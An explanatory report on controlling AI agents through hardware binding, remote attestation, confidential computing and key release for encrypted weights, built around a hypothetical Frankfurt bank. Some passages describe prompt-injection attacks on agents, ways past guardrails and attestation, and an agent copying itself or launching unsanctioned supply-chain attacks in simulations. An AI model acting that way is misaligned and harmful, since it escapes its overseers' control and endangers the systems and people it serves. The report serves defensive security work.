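# Tying AI agents to specific hardware and locations as a means of control

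## What it means to tie an agent to a machine and a place

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Tying an agent to hardware and a location means setting it up to run only on approved machines, in approved places, and to take instructions only from approved people. Most of the technology for this is older than AI agents. Security chips have shipped in ordinary computers since 2003, and cloud companies already rent out processors that encrypt the data in their memory.

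Agents need to be tied to hardware because software is easy to copy. Anyone who can copy and read a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it, and many copies can run at the same time. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of one copy without binding it to hardware. API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, do not solve this problem, because two copies with the same key look identical to any service they call. The paper cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

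### An agent is in several places at once

An agent often involves four machines, although people speak of where it runs as if there were only one. The model's weights are on the chips that do the calculation. The harness, which is the program that feeds the model inputs, holds its credentials and carries out its tool calls, may run on a different server. The tools, such as databases, payment systems and a scratch computer for running code, may belong to another company. The person giving the instructions is at a laptop somewhere else.

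*Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the problems with running an agent on a single machine. The engineers first put everything except the model in one container, a sealed-off package of software on a server. If the container failed, the session record was lost. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Code the model wrote also ran alongside the credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by getting the model to read its own environment.

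The engineers therefore separated the model and harness from the sandboxes and tools, and both from the session log. They put the credentials for many outside tools in a vault, where a separate proxy fetches them, so the harness no longer holds them. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use. Spreading an agent out can therefore make it faster and more reliable, and a developer who had to keep it all in one place would give up some of that speed or reliability.

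Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which customers can now run the sandbox on their own servers while the harness, the loop that directs the agent, stays on Anthropic's. If a customer then says "our agent runs in our data centre", that is true of the files and tools but not of the model's weights or the harness. Anyone who protects one part of an agent and assumes the others are safe makes the same mistake. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, describes a simple case in which one protected area holds the model, its memory and its credentials. Even there, external storage and tools remain wholly or partly outside the protected area.

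### A bank in Frankfurt

In a hypothetical case, a bank runs an agent on sixteen GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, in one Frankfurt data centre. The bank rents the GPUs from a cloud company and licenses the model from its developer. The agent has access to payment records, and two named employees may give it instructions. The bank has approved only this arrangement.

Sixteen GPUs is a realistic number for running a very large model. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a 16-GPU cluster as the smallest that can run the model at its native precision with long inputs on one common type of chip. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists a 16-GPU configuration for a newer model in the series.

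The bank example is also plausible. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, though Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that most current uses involve limited autonomy. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, examines agents with more autonomy than the Frankfurt agent, able to start payments within a mandate without fresh human approval. It finds that such systems have a small market share and are mostly at an early stage.

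European law gives the bank a reason to care where its computing happens. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires contracts for computing services to name the regions or countries where the supplier provides the service and processes the data. A contract doesn't prove that the cloud company complies with it, so the bank may also want evidence.

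### Four questions

For the Frankfurt bank, control over the agent comes down to four questions:

1. What software is running? It should be the approved weights and harness, unaltered.
2. On which machine? It should be those sixteen GPUs and the servers that hold them, and not others of the same make.
3. Where does that machine stand? It should be in the Frankfurt data centre.
4. Who commands the agent? It should be the two named members of staff.

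An agent can meet the requirements of one of these questions and fail another. A perfect copy of the weights and harness is still the approved software when it runs on rented chips in another country. Approved chips are still approved after somebody has moved them. An agent with the right software, on the right chips, in the right building, may be working for a stranger who has stolen an employee's login.

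Questions two and three are the easiest to confuse. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identities, credits remote attestation (a signed statement of a machine's software that a distant party can check) with establishing both what is running and where. Here "where" can only mean a hardware platform. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) treats NVIDIA's version of attestation as strong evidence about a device and its configuration, but no evidence of its physical location. Regulators care about physical location, and a chip keeps its keys when someone moves it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) applies the point to an online bank whose customers cannot cryptographically confirm that its protected machines are in a reputable cloud.

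Existing systems of machine identity also leave out physical location. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model (its weights), an agent (its configuration and tools), a workload (one running process on one host) and a delegated authority (what a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do). These identities cover the software, the host and the chain of command, but none specifies where the host is.

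### Hashes, keys and protected chips

The controls use a few tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a very different one, and with a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a string. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint, and engineers call the fingerprint of the software loaded on a machine a measurement. The Frankfurt bank could keep the measurement of its approved software and compare it with what the servers report. A match would show that the software is the same, but not that it is any good. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one chipmaker's system, points out that software with a hidden backdoor gets an accurate measurement like any other.

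A digital signature helps establish where a message came from. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature and detect any later change to the message. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the private key, and a stolen copy of the key works just as well. This is why there is interest in keeping keys in hardware. If the key is inside a chip and nobody can extract it, its signature identifies one physical device.

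The chip's maker vouches for it by signing a certificate for the chip's public key. The chain of checks ends at the root of trust, a component that the checker accepts without verifying and that every later check depends on. It is usually a key fixed in a chip. If the root is untrustworthy, the later checks will pass anyway. *Roots of Trust*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains why designers often put the root in hardware, where malware cannot tamper with it.

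The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a common piece of hardware for tying an agent to a machine. It is a security chip that stores keys and signs records of what a computer has started. Prado explains in *Introduction to TPM (Trusted Platform Module)* that the computer hashes each component of its system, including the firmware and the core of the operating system, and the TPM stores the hashes for a remote party to check later. A TPM does not hide a running program from someone who can read the computer's memory.

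The machine needs a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine is not supposed to read or alter. In a cloud, the main concern is the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's virtual computer. In AMD's design, as Asad and colleagues describe it, a small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual computer, and the chip encrypts that computer's private data before sending it to memory. The hypervisor never receives the key, so the cloud company's own software cannot read the virtual computer, which is called a confidential virtual machine. The small processor also signs the measurement of the software at launch, using a key derived from fuses in the chip.

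Large models run mostly on GPUs, outside the main processor. Of the six trusted execution environment (TEE) platforms that Forough and colleagues compare, only NVIDIA's H100 extends the protected area into GPU memory.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) sorts what trusted computers can offer into integrity (the program ran as claimed), confidentiality (outsiders could not see the data) and availability (the service stays up). AMD's design aims for integrity and confidentiality but not availability, since the cloud company can turn the machine off.

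The customer of a TEE still has to trust AMD's factory, firmware and handling of keys, and has to trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack its circuits. Asad and colleagues point out that the host usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust the same company in one role that the TEE is designed to distrust in the other. This gives the bank a second reason, besides the law, to ask where the machine is, because a chip's signature deserves more confidence when the chip is in a guarded building than when it is somewhere unsecured.

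### Five adversaries

The value of tying an agent to a machine and a place depends on who is attacking. Forough and colleagues rank four kinds of attacker: an outsider with no special access, another customer on the same hardware, the infrastructure operator, and a compromised agent in a group of agents. Tying an agent to a place needs a somewhat different list, because some attackers want to run the model elsewhere and others own the machine.

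A thief of model weights wants a copy to take away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with research know-how, which generally does not exist as a single digital artifact. Because weights do, they are convenient to steal but presumably also easier to lock up. An earlier RAND report warned that a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. A rule about who may instruct the Frankfurt agent would not stop the thief, who could write a new harness and instruct the stolen copy. The obstacle has to be a control on the weights themselves, such as encryption that only approved machines can undo.

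The dishonest cloud operator already has the machine and can use the hypervisor to pause the bank's virtual computer, take a snapshot of it or move it to another server. Without a TEE, the operator can also read the payment records. TEEs exist mainly to stop this adversary, but they do less against an operator who lies about where the machine is. According to *Proof of Cloud*, commercial TEEs implicitly rely on the platform's owner to describe the hardware environment truthfully, so the operator could bill the bank for servers in Frankfurt and run the work somewhere cheaper.

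A remote hijacker never touches the hardware, but might steal an employee's login or plant instructions in a document that the agent will read (prompt injection). Every check on the software, the chips and the building would still pass, because none of them has changed. Forough and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the meaning of the text that reaches the model, which hardware isolation cannot evaluate.

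The lawful owner of the hardware becomes an adversary when the controls serve somebody else. Suppose the Frankfurt bank buys its sixteen GPUs instead of renting them. The model's developer may want the weights to stay on those chips, or a government may have attached conditions to their sale, as chip export controls do. The owner then has a strong motive to get round the limit, unlimited time, and the right to open the case. Critics of trusted computing objected to this use of hardware long before AI agents, and the free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". The arrangement also has a practical weakness, because AMD's threat model excludes invasive physical attacks, which an owner is unusually well placed to carry out.

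The last threat is the agent itself, if it pursues goals that nobody gave it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet. Its results from the third quarter of 2025 showed several of those skills improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. Hardware binding could hinder an agent that tried to copy itself out of Frankfurt, since encrypted weights are useless on a machine without the key. But an agent that stayed there would still have approved software, approved chips and live access to payment records. Forough and colleagues stress that a TEE executes an unsafe plan as exactly as a safe one. The encryption that keeps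 the cloud operator from reading the bank's data would also keep the operator from seeing what the agent was doing.

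## How a machine proves what it is running

The Frankfurt bank can't see what is running on its rented GPUs, so it has to rely on messages from the servers. Ordinary status messages are little help, because altered software can send any message its author likes. With remote attestation, each program measures the next one before starting it, and the key that signs the measurements is kept in hardware that the software cannot rewrite.

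Most of the vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334, January 2023), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The document defines each party's role and leaves the exact messages to other documents. The machine being examined is the attester, and the facts it sends about itself are evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result, for example by granting access to a database. An endorser, usually the chip's maker, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

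In Frankfurt, the rented servers are the attesters and the bank's payment-records system is the relying party. The bank still has to choose a verifier. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US non-profit MITRE and two companies, describes three options. The customer can check evidence directly against the chipmaker's certificates, use a checking service run by the cloud company, or use one run by the chipmaker. The draft does not rank them, but a bank that worries about a dishonest cloud operator should avoid the cloud company's service, because the operator would be checking its own servers.

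### From start-up to a decision

When the server starts, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and then starts it. The bootloader hashes and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for an application. A tampered bootloader cannot remove its own hash, because the program before it has already signed the hash or stored it where the bootloader cannot change it. Nothing hashes the first program, which is the root of trust. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor's security hardware computes the first hash before the virtual machine launches.

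If the server has a TPM, the hashes go into registers on that chip. The chip does not overwrite a register with each new measurement. It joins the measurement to the old value and stores the hash of the two:

new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the final value as a function of the exact sequence of components loaded. Malware that starts late can add to the register, but it cannot restore the earlier value without a restart. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, and the verifier has to trust that component too.

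The verifier also needs to know that the evidence is recent. Otherwise a dishonest operator could save Monday's good report, change the software on Tuesday and send the saved report on Wednesday. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the machine includes it in the material it signs. If the same number comes back under a valid signature, the machine must have signed after the verifier generated the number. Signed timestamps can also show that evidence is recent, but many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock. Alternatively, a central service can send the same short-lived identifier to many machines, so the verifier doesn't have to track a separate number for each.

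A nonce shows the earliest time the machine could have signed its report, but the machine may have taken the measurements weeks before, at start-up. The software could also change just after the machine signs. Birkholz and colleagues treat this gap as unavoidable and leave each verifier to decide how old a report it will accept.

The verifier checks the report's signature and follows the certificates back to a root certificate it already holds. It also checks that the nonce matches the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debugging tools, which can read protected memory, are off. Then it compares the measurements with the reference values and passes its result to the relying party, which makes the decision under its own rules.

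The certificate chain proves only that some genuine chip of the right make signed the report. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The Frankfurt bank can give its verifier a list of the public keys of its own GPUs and servers. The verifier can then tell which machine is running the agent, provided that the private keys stay inside the chips. Anyone who obtains one of those keys, in the factory or afterwards, can forge reports that pass every check.

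### The attestation token

RFC 9334 doesn't define a format for the evidence. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, do so in RFC 9711, a proposed standard of April 2025. An EAT is a protected list of claims, usually under a signature, and each claim has a name and a value. These are some of the claims that matter to the bank:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier's random number, with at least 64 bits of randomness |
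| Entity ID | A permanent serial number for one device |
| Manufacturer ID | The company that made the hardware |
| Software name and version | Plain text that identifies the software |
| Measurements | Hashes or other evidence of the software present |
| Debug status | One of five levels, from "enabled" to permanently off |
| Location | Latitude and longitude, with optional details such as accuracy |

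No claim is required, and receivers normally ignore claims they don't recognise. A token can therefore be valid and still lack the one fact the bank needs. RFC 9711 addresses this through profiles, which specify the claims and cryptography for a particular use. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has a profile for evidence from devices.

Tokens can also nest, so that a server's token contains one for each of the server's parts. The receiver must not assume that debugging is off in a part just because it is off in the server.

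RFC 9711 has no claims specific to AI models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a draft from an engineer at the Chinese company Huawei, proposes some. They cover the hash of the model's weights and architecture, the training dataset, the policy on inputs, how long the agent keeps data, and the addresses it may call. An agent with several models has a nested entry for each. If one entry fails, the whole token fails unless the deployment's policy allows partial trust.

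Attestation supports some of these claims much better than others. A machine can hash the weights it has just loaded, but it cannot measure which data somebody used to train them, so a verifier has to trust whoever wrote that claim. If the model runs behind another company's API, the customer can't hash the weights either, and the draft relies on a model name that the provider vouches for. The draft usefully lists what a verifier might ask about an agent, but nobody has to implement it. Its security section is blank, and this version expired on 27 August 2026.

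### Combining processor and GPU reports

A server's main processor and its GPUs often come from different makers and sign their reports with unrelated keys. The bank therefore receives separate reports and has to check that they come from the same server. Otherwise an operator could pair a good processor report from one server with a good GPU report from another.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the GPU's report to the processor's. Software in the confidential virtual machine first checks the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it. It then requests a report from the processor that contains the hash of the GPU's report, the user's nonce and the hash of a public key for the connection. The processor's signature covers all three.

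Spina and colleagues describe a different link, in which the machine derives the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's. The verifier can recompute the nonce to confirm that both reports were produced for the same request. Each GPU needs its own report, and if one GPU fails verification, the whole machine fails. They offer this as guidance rather than a requirement because GPU makers are still changing their designs.

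The report includes the connection key so that the bank can check that it is talking to the machine that signed the report. This prevents relay attacks, in which a genuine machine produces a valid report while the bank's data goes to another machine. Many companies put a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers, in front of their systems. Spina and colleagues warn that a load balancer breaks the link between the report and the connection if it decrypts the traffic, because the customer's encrypted connection then ends at the load balancer and not at the protected machine.

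### One check that passes and one that fails

Suppose the bank's sixteen GPUs are split evenly between two servers with AMD processors. When the agent asks for the day's payment records, the bank's verifier sends a nonce to both servers. Each server returns one report for its confidential virtual machine and one for each of its eight GPUs, so the verifier has eighteen reports to check.

Every signature traces back to AMD or NVIDIA, and every chip's key is on the bank's list. Each report contains the expected nonce. The firmware is current and debugging is off. The measurements of the operating system, harness and weights match the ones the bank recorded when it approved the agent. The payment system then uses the public keys in the reports to connect to the servers and gives the agent access.

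That night an administrator at the cloud company replaces the weights on the storage disk with a compressed version that is cheaper to run. The next morning the chips are still genuine, the signatures are valid and the nonces are right, but the hash of the weights is different. The verifier returns a failure, and the payment system denies access. The bank can tell that the weights changed, but not why. It would have got the same result if the model's developer had issued a legitimate update and the bank had forgotten to add the new hash to its list.

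Sokolov tested much the same logic on a software imitation of a TPM. A good report with a fresh nonce was marked "Attested". When Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the model, the signature remained valid but the result was "Contested". An old report checked against a new nonce was marked "Expired". A forged record of the agent's action was rejected because the signature covered a hash of the true record. Since the test used an emulator and a placeholder for the model, it confirms that the checks work together but provides no evidence about the security of real hardware.

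The Frankfurt check caught the swap only because the weights had been measured, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this. One reason, according to Spina and colleagues, is that weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at start-up. They prefer to store the weights encrypted, so that decryption detects any change and the owner can release the key only to approved machines.

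### Omega

Ordinary attestation of a confidential virtual machine covers the machine's image as a single block. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its instructions and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tune a model for a task. These parts may come from different companies and change at different times. Bodea and colleagues built a system called Omega that measures each part separately. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, using AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

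The measurements build up in layers. Before the virtual machine launches, the processor measures a small program called the trusted monitor. The monitor holds reference values for the firmware and the kernel, and start-up continues only if both match. A new user checks this platform and the GPU once and agrees on an encryption key with the platform. When someone first runs an agent application, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy and stores the results. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's own policy and the output. The final report combines these with the stored measurements and a nonce, so the user can tell which code, model and rules produced each answer.

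Attesting in layers saves a lot of time. On average over 100 runs, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting an input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Repeating every step would add nearly 26 seconds to each request.

Omega was also 5% to 20% faster per turn than a setup with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent, but on average 36% slower than ordinary containers without hardware protection. These comparisons exclude the time spent on measurement.

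Omega also enforces policies, which might let an agent call a purchasing tool only once or require the user's approval before a transfer. A program outside the agent's control checks every tool call and every message to another agent against these policies.

Bodea and colleagues tested this with simulated tools and five kinds of attack that planted malicious instructions in the agent's context, using 20 user prompts for each kind. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the policies and never with them. However, for one kind of attack, which included inflating the amount of a money transfer, the defence was to ask the user for confirmation, so a user who clicked "yes" without reading would have let the transfer through.

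The researchers wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so the zeros show that the rules work against anticipated attacks. The policies also restored only part of the accuracy that the models lost to the attacks. The strongest model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71.2% with malicious instructions in its context, and 81% once the policy was added. The weakest of the three models scored 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%.

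The policy program, not attestation, blocked these attacks, and it could have done so on an unprotected server. Attestation lets a remote user confirm that the program was running with the right policy. Bodea and colleagues used an automated tool to prove that their protocol gives this assurance if the hardware's reports are sound.

The Omega prototype that was tested lacked two parts of the design, the measured start-up and the hardware privilege levels that are meant to keep agents away from the monitor. The evaluation is therefore better evidence about speed and policies than about isolation. Omega also doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing.

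### Proof-of-Guardrail

A user may care most about one part of an agent, such as its guardrail, a program that screens what goes into and comes out of the agent. Many developers say their agents have guardrails, but a customer on the internet can't tell whether one ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) designed a way to prove that a guardrail ran without making developers publish their agents.

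The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a public wrapper program and runs the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it. The wrapper then loads the private agent and passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each response, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the agent's answer. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the report. The report proves that this guardrail ran when the agent produced this answer, but it contains no measurement of the agent itself.

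Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE. Producing a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. Most of the difference came from having to hold the guardrail and everything it runs on in memory. The checks caught all 10 simulated cases of altered guardrail code, all 100 of altered reports and all 100 of altered answers.

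Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should read or advertise the result as "proof-of-safety". One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. An unsafe answer that it missed would still come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and find ways past it. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail from inside, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only text prompts and no executable code.

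The method also relies on Amazon to measure the code correctly, so it suits a customer who distrusts the agent's developer but trusts Amazon. The Frankfurt bank may instead distrust Amazon.

### The same software can behave differently

A measurement identifies software but does not predict what the software will do. This matters more for agents than for most programs, because a planted instruction can change an agent's behaviour without changing its measurements. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as its measurement suggests, and do not try to defend against its later compromise.

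Language models often choose their words partly at random, which makes it harder still to check their behaviour afterwards. An auditor who runs the same model on the same input may get a different answer. Sokolov concludes that a signed report can tie an answer to a machine in a known state, but cannot show that the model would always give that answer.

A hash is therefore most useful when somebody has already tested the software it identifies. The bank can use it to confirm that the Frankfurt agent is the one its staff examined, but evidence of how that agent behaves has to come from the tests.

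### Checking again while the agent runs

A server can also pass the check at start-up and later load unauthorised code or suffer an intrusion into its kernel, while the original report remains valid. Spina and colleagues therefore propose continuous attestation. By default, their framework checks every 60 seconds the hardware and firmware, the installed software, and the machine's activity as it runs. The checks on activity look for changes to important kernel tables, new kernel modules, unexpected programs and connections to unapproved addresses.

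The program that judges this evidence runs inside or next to the protected area. The raw data can run to gigabytes and may be private, so the program sends out only a signed verdict. Each verdict has a higher number than the last, so an old one can't be replayed. If a machine sends no report for twice the reporting interval, or two minutes by default, the system treats it as failed. A failure cancels any earlier approval, and a restarted machine has to go through the whole check again.

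For the Frankfurt bank, this would cut the time an intruder's program could run unnoticed from weeks to about a minute, if the checks detected it, though an agent with access to a payment system can still do a lot of harm in that time.

Spina and colleagues also admit that an intruder who stays within the machine's normal pattern of activity will not set off an alarm. Data hidden in permitted connections can get past the checks, and so can some of the Python code that AI systems load as they run. Prompt injection is outside the framework's scope. The May 2026 version is a draft specification, and an open-source reference implementation is still to come.

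### No evidence of location

None of these checks shows the bank where the machine is. RFC 9711 includes an optional location claim, but the machine may have stored its position hours before it made the token, and the bank would have to trust whatever supplied the coordinates. Messous's draft includes a claim about geographic regions, but the claim describes the training data, not where the agent runs.

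If the cloud company moved both servers out of Frankfurt overnight and changed nothing else, the bank's verifier would receive the same eighteen valid reports in the morning. The list of approved keys would not reveal the move. Even if the bank's staff had compiled it in the data centre, it would show only that the machines were there that day.

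## Encrypting a model so that only approved machines can run it

When the Frankfurt agent fails its check, the payment system denies it access, but the servers can still run the model, and so can anyone else with a copy of the weights. To restrict the model itself, its developer can encrypt the weights and use what engineers call key release, in which a separate service gives the key only to machines that pass attestation.

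Never decrypting the weights would be safer. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers, makes this possible in principle but is far too slow. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes a file format for distributing encrypted models, cites a result in which a model with about 100 million parameters took several minutes to complete a single pass. A trillion-parameter model is ten thousand times larger and needs at least one pass for every few words it writes. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and the aim is to keep that place as small and well guarded as possible.

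### How a machine gets the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, gives a reference design. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, and usually encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the key service. The encrypted weights and encrypted data key can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage.

A program called a loader runs inside the protected area of the server. It contains no secrets of its own, since anyone with the program file could dig them out, and one loader can serve many models. It gets the key in four steps:

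1. The loader copies the encrypted weights into the protected area and opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the service the encrypted data key and a signed attestation report that includes the temporary public key.
3. The service checks the report against its policy. If the report passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
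4. The loader recovers the data key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights.

The cloud company's software carries all these messages but cannot read the data key, because the temporary private key never leaves the protected area. In Frankfurt, the policy could require both the approved loader's measurement and a chip key on the bank's list, so a seventeenth GPU of the same make in the same room would not get the data key.

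The loader can read the weights, so a loader that also wrote them to a disk would defeat the scheme. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect its source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program. If the cloud company built the loader alone, the developer could not rule out a hidden function that leaked the weights.

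The white paper describes a design and some of its risks. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for private AI services, points out that the white paper came without an implementation that anyone could deploy. *OpenPcc* also finds the security of Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify, because Google has released neither its code nor the compiled program. Key release is nevertheless available commercially. Spectro Cloud, a software company, describes a joint product in which its partner Fortanix checks the machines and releases the keys.

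### Who runs the key service

The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own key service, which may already support policies for protected machines. But the company then has physical and network access to the service that is meant to keep the weights from the company. Anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account could also edit the policy to give themselves access.

The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine. It must then write software that checks attestation reports correctly and protects the keys, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a hard engineering job. The protected server must also reach the service over an outside network.

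A third option is to run the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. The top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights, meant for models that states might try to steal, effectively require this. However, some protected machines cannot store secrets permanently, so the key service may have to run continuously to avoid losing its keys.

For the Frankfurt model, the developer would probably want to run the key service on its own machine, because it distrusts the cloud company, among others. The bank would then need the developer to release the key every time a server restarted. Whoever runs the key service can stop the agent by refusing to release the key, even if the bank objects.

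### From storage to GPU memory

The weights leave storage encrypted and stay encrypted until they reach the private memory of the confidential virtual machine, where the loader decrypts them.

Like the hypervisor, the GPU cannot read this memory. Software in the virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights again, using a key it has established with the GPU, and places them in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU copies them over the PCIe link, which connects it to the processor, and decrypts them. NVIDIA has published only an outline of this design, and most of the code is closed, so much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the design by intercepting the communication between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU.

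Sources differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they do. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU can only use the weights in unencrypted form. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, agree, and describe a firewall that blocks outside access. Their account fits the measurements better, since calculations inside the GPU ran at 99.8% of normal speed in their tests.

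The developer's last stage of protection therefore depends on the physical chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues think such an attack would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects a process enclave, which is a selected part of one application. Later designs protect more:

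| Type | Examples | What it protects | Main limits for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Intel SGX | Selected parts of an application | Little memory in early versions, special software, no GPU memory |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual computer, including its operating system | More software to trust, no GPU memory |
| Confidential GPU | NVIDIA H100 and later | GPU memory and calculations, and data on the way to the GPU | Relies on a protected processor as well |

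An enclave requires trusting the least software, so it is a reasonable place to run something small, such as a key service. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the US research institute MIRI, explains that developers had to write special software for early enclaves, whereas confidential virtual machines can run ordinary applications. But these virtual machines include an entire operating system inside the protected area, and a flaw in that system could expose the weights.

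The H100's protection depends on the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds the sensitive data before the GPU does and also configures the GPU, so an intruder who takes over the virtual machine defeats the protection of both.

NVIDIA has since extended the idea to servers that a customer rents whole. According to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026), NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 to let developers run frontier models on dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies and other businesses while protecting the model and the data.

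In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang reported from an October 2025 workshop that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support such protection. An AI chip without it can be attached to a protected processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the chip and the processor.

The protected areas on phones and other small devices are too small and slow to run a whole language model. Some designs therefore disguise the weights mathematically inside the protected area and do the heavy calculation outside it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) concludes that no combination of the usual disguises effectively hides the directions of the columns in the weight matrices. A developer who relied on these disguises would expose part of the model on every device.

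### What confidential GPUs cost in speed

Two 2026 studies measured the overhead of this protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs by comparing the same work with protection on and off. Both used Intel's confidential virtual machines. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs. Yin and Wang, of the company Phala, tested B300 GPUs and the cheaper RTX Pro 6000.

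| Study | GPUs | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Same model and workload | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Same model, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
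| Asad and Grunseid | 1 × B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, limited rate of requests | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, steady text generation | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, steady text generation | 27.6% |

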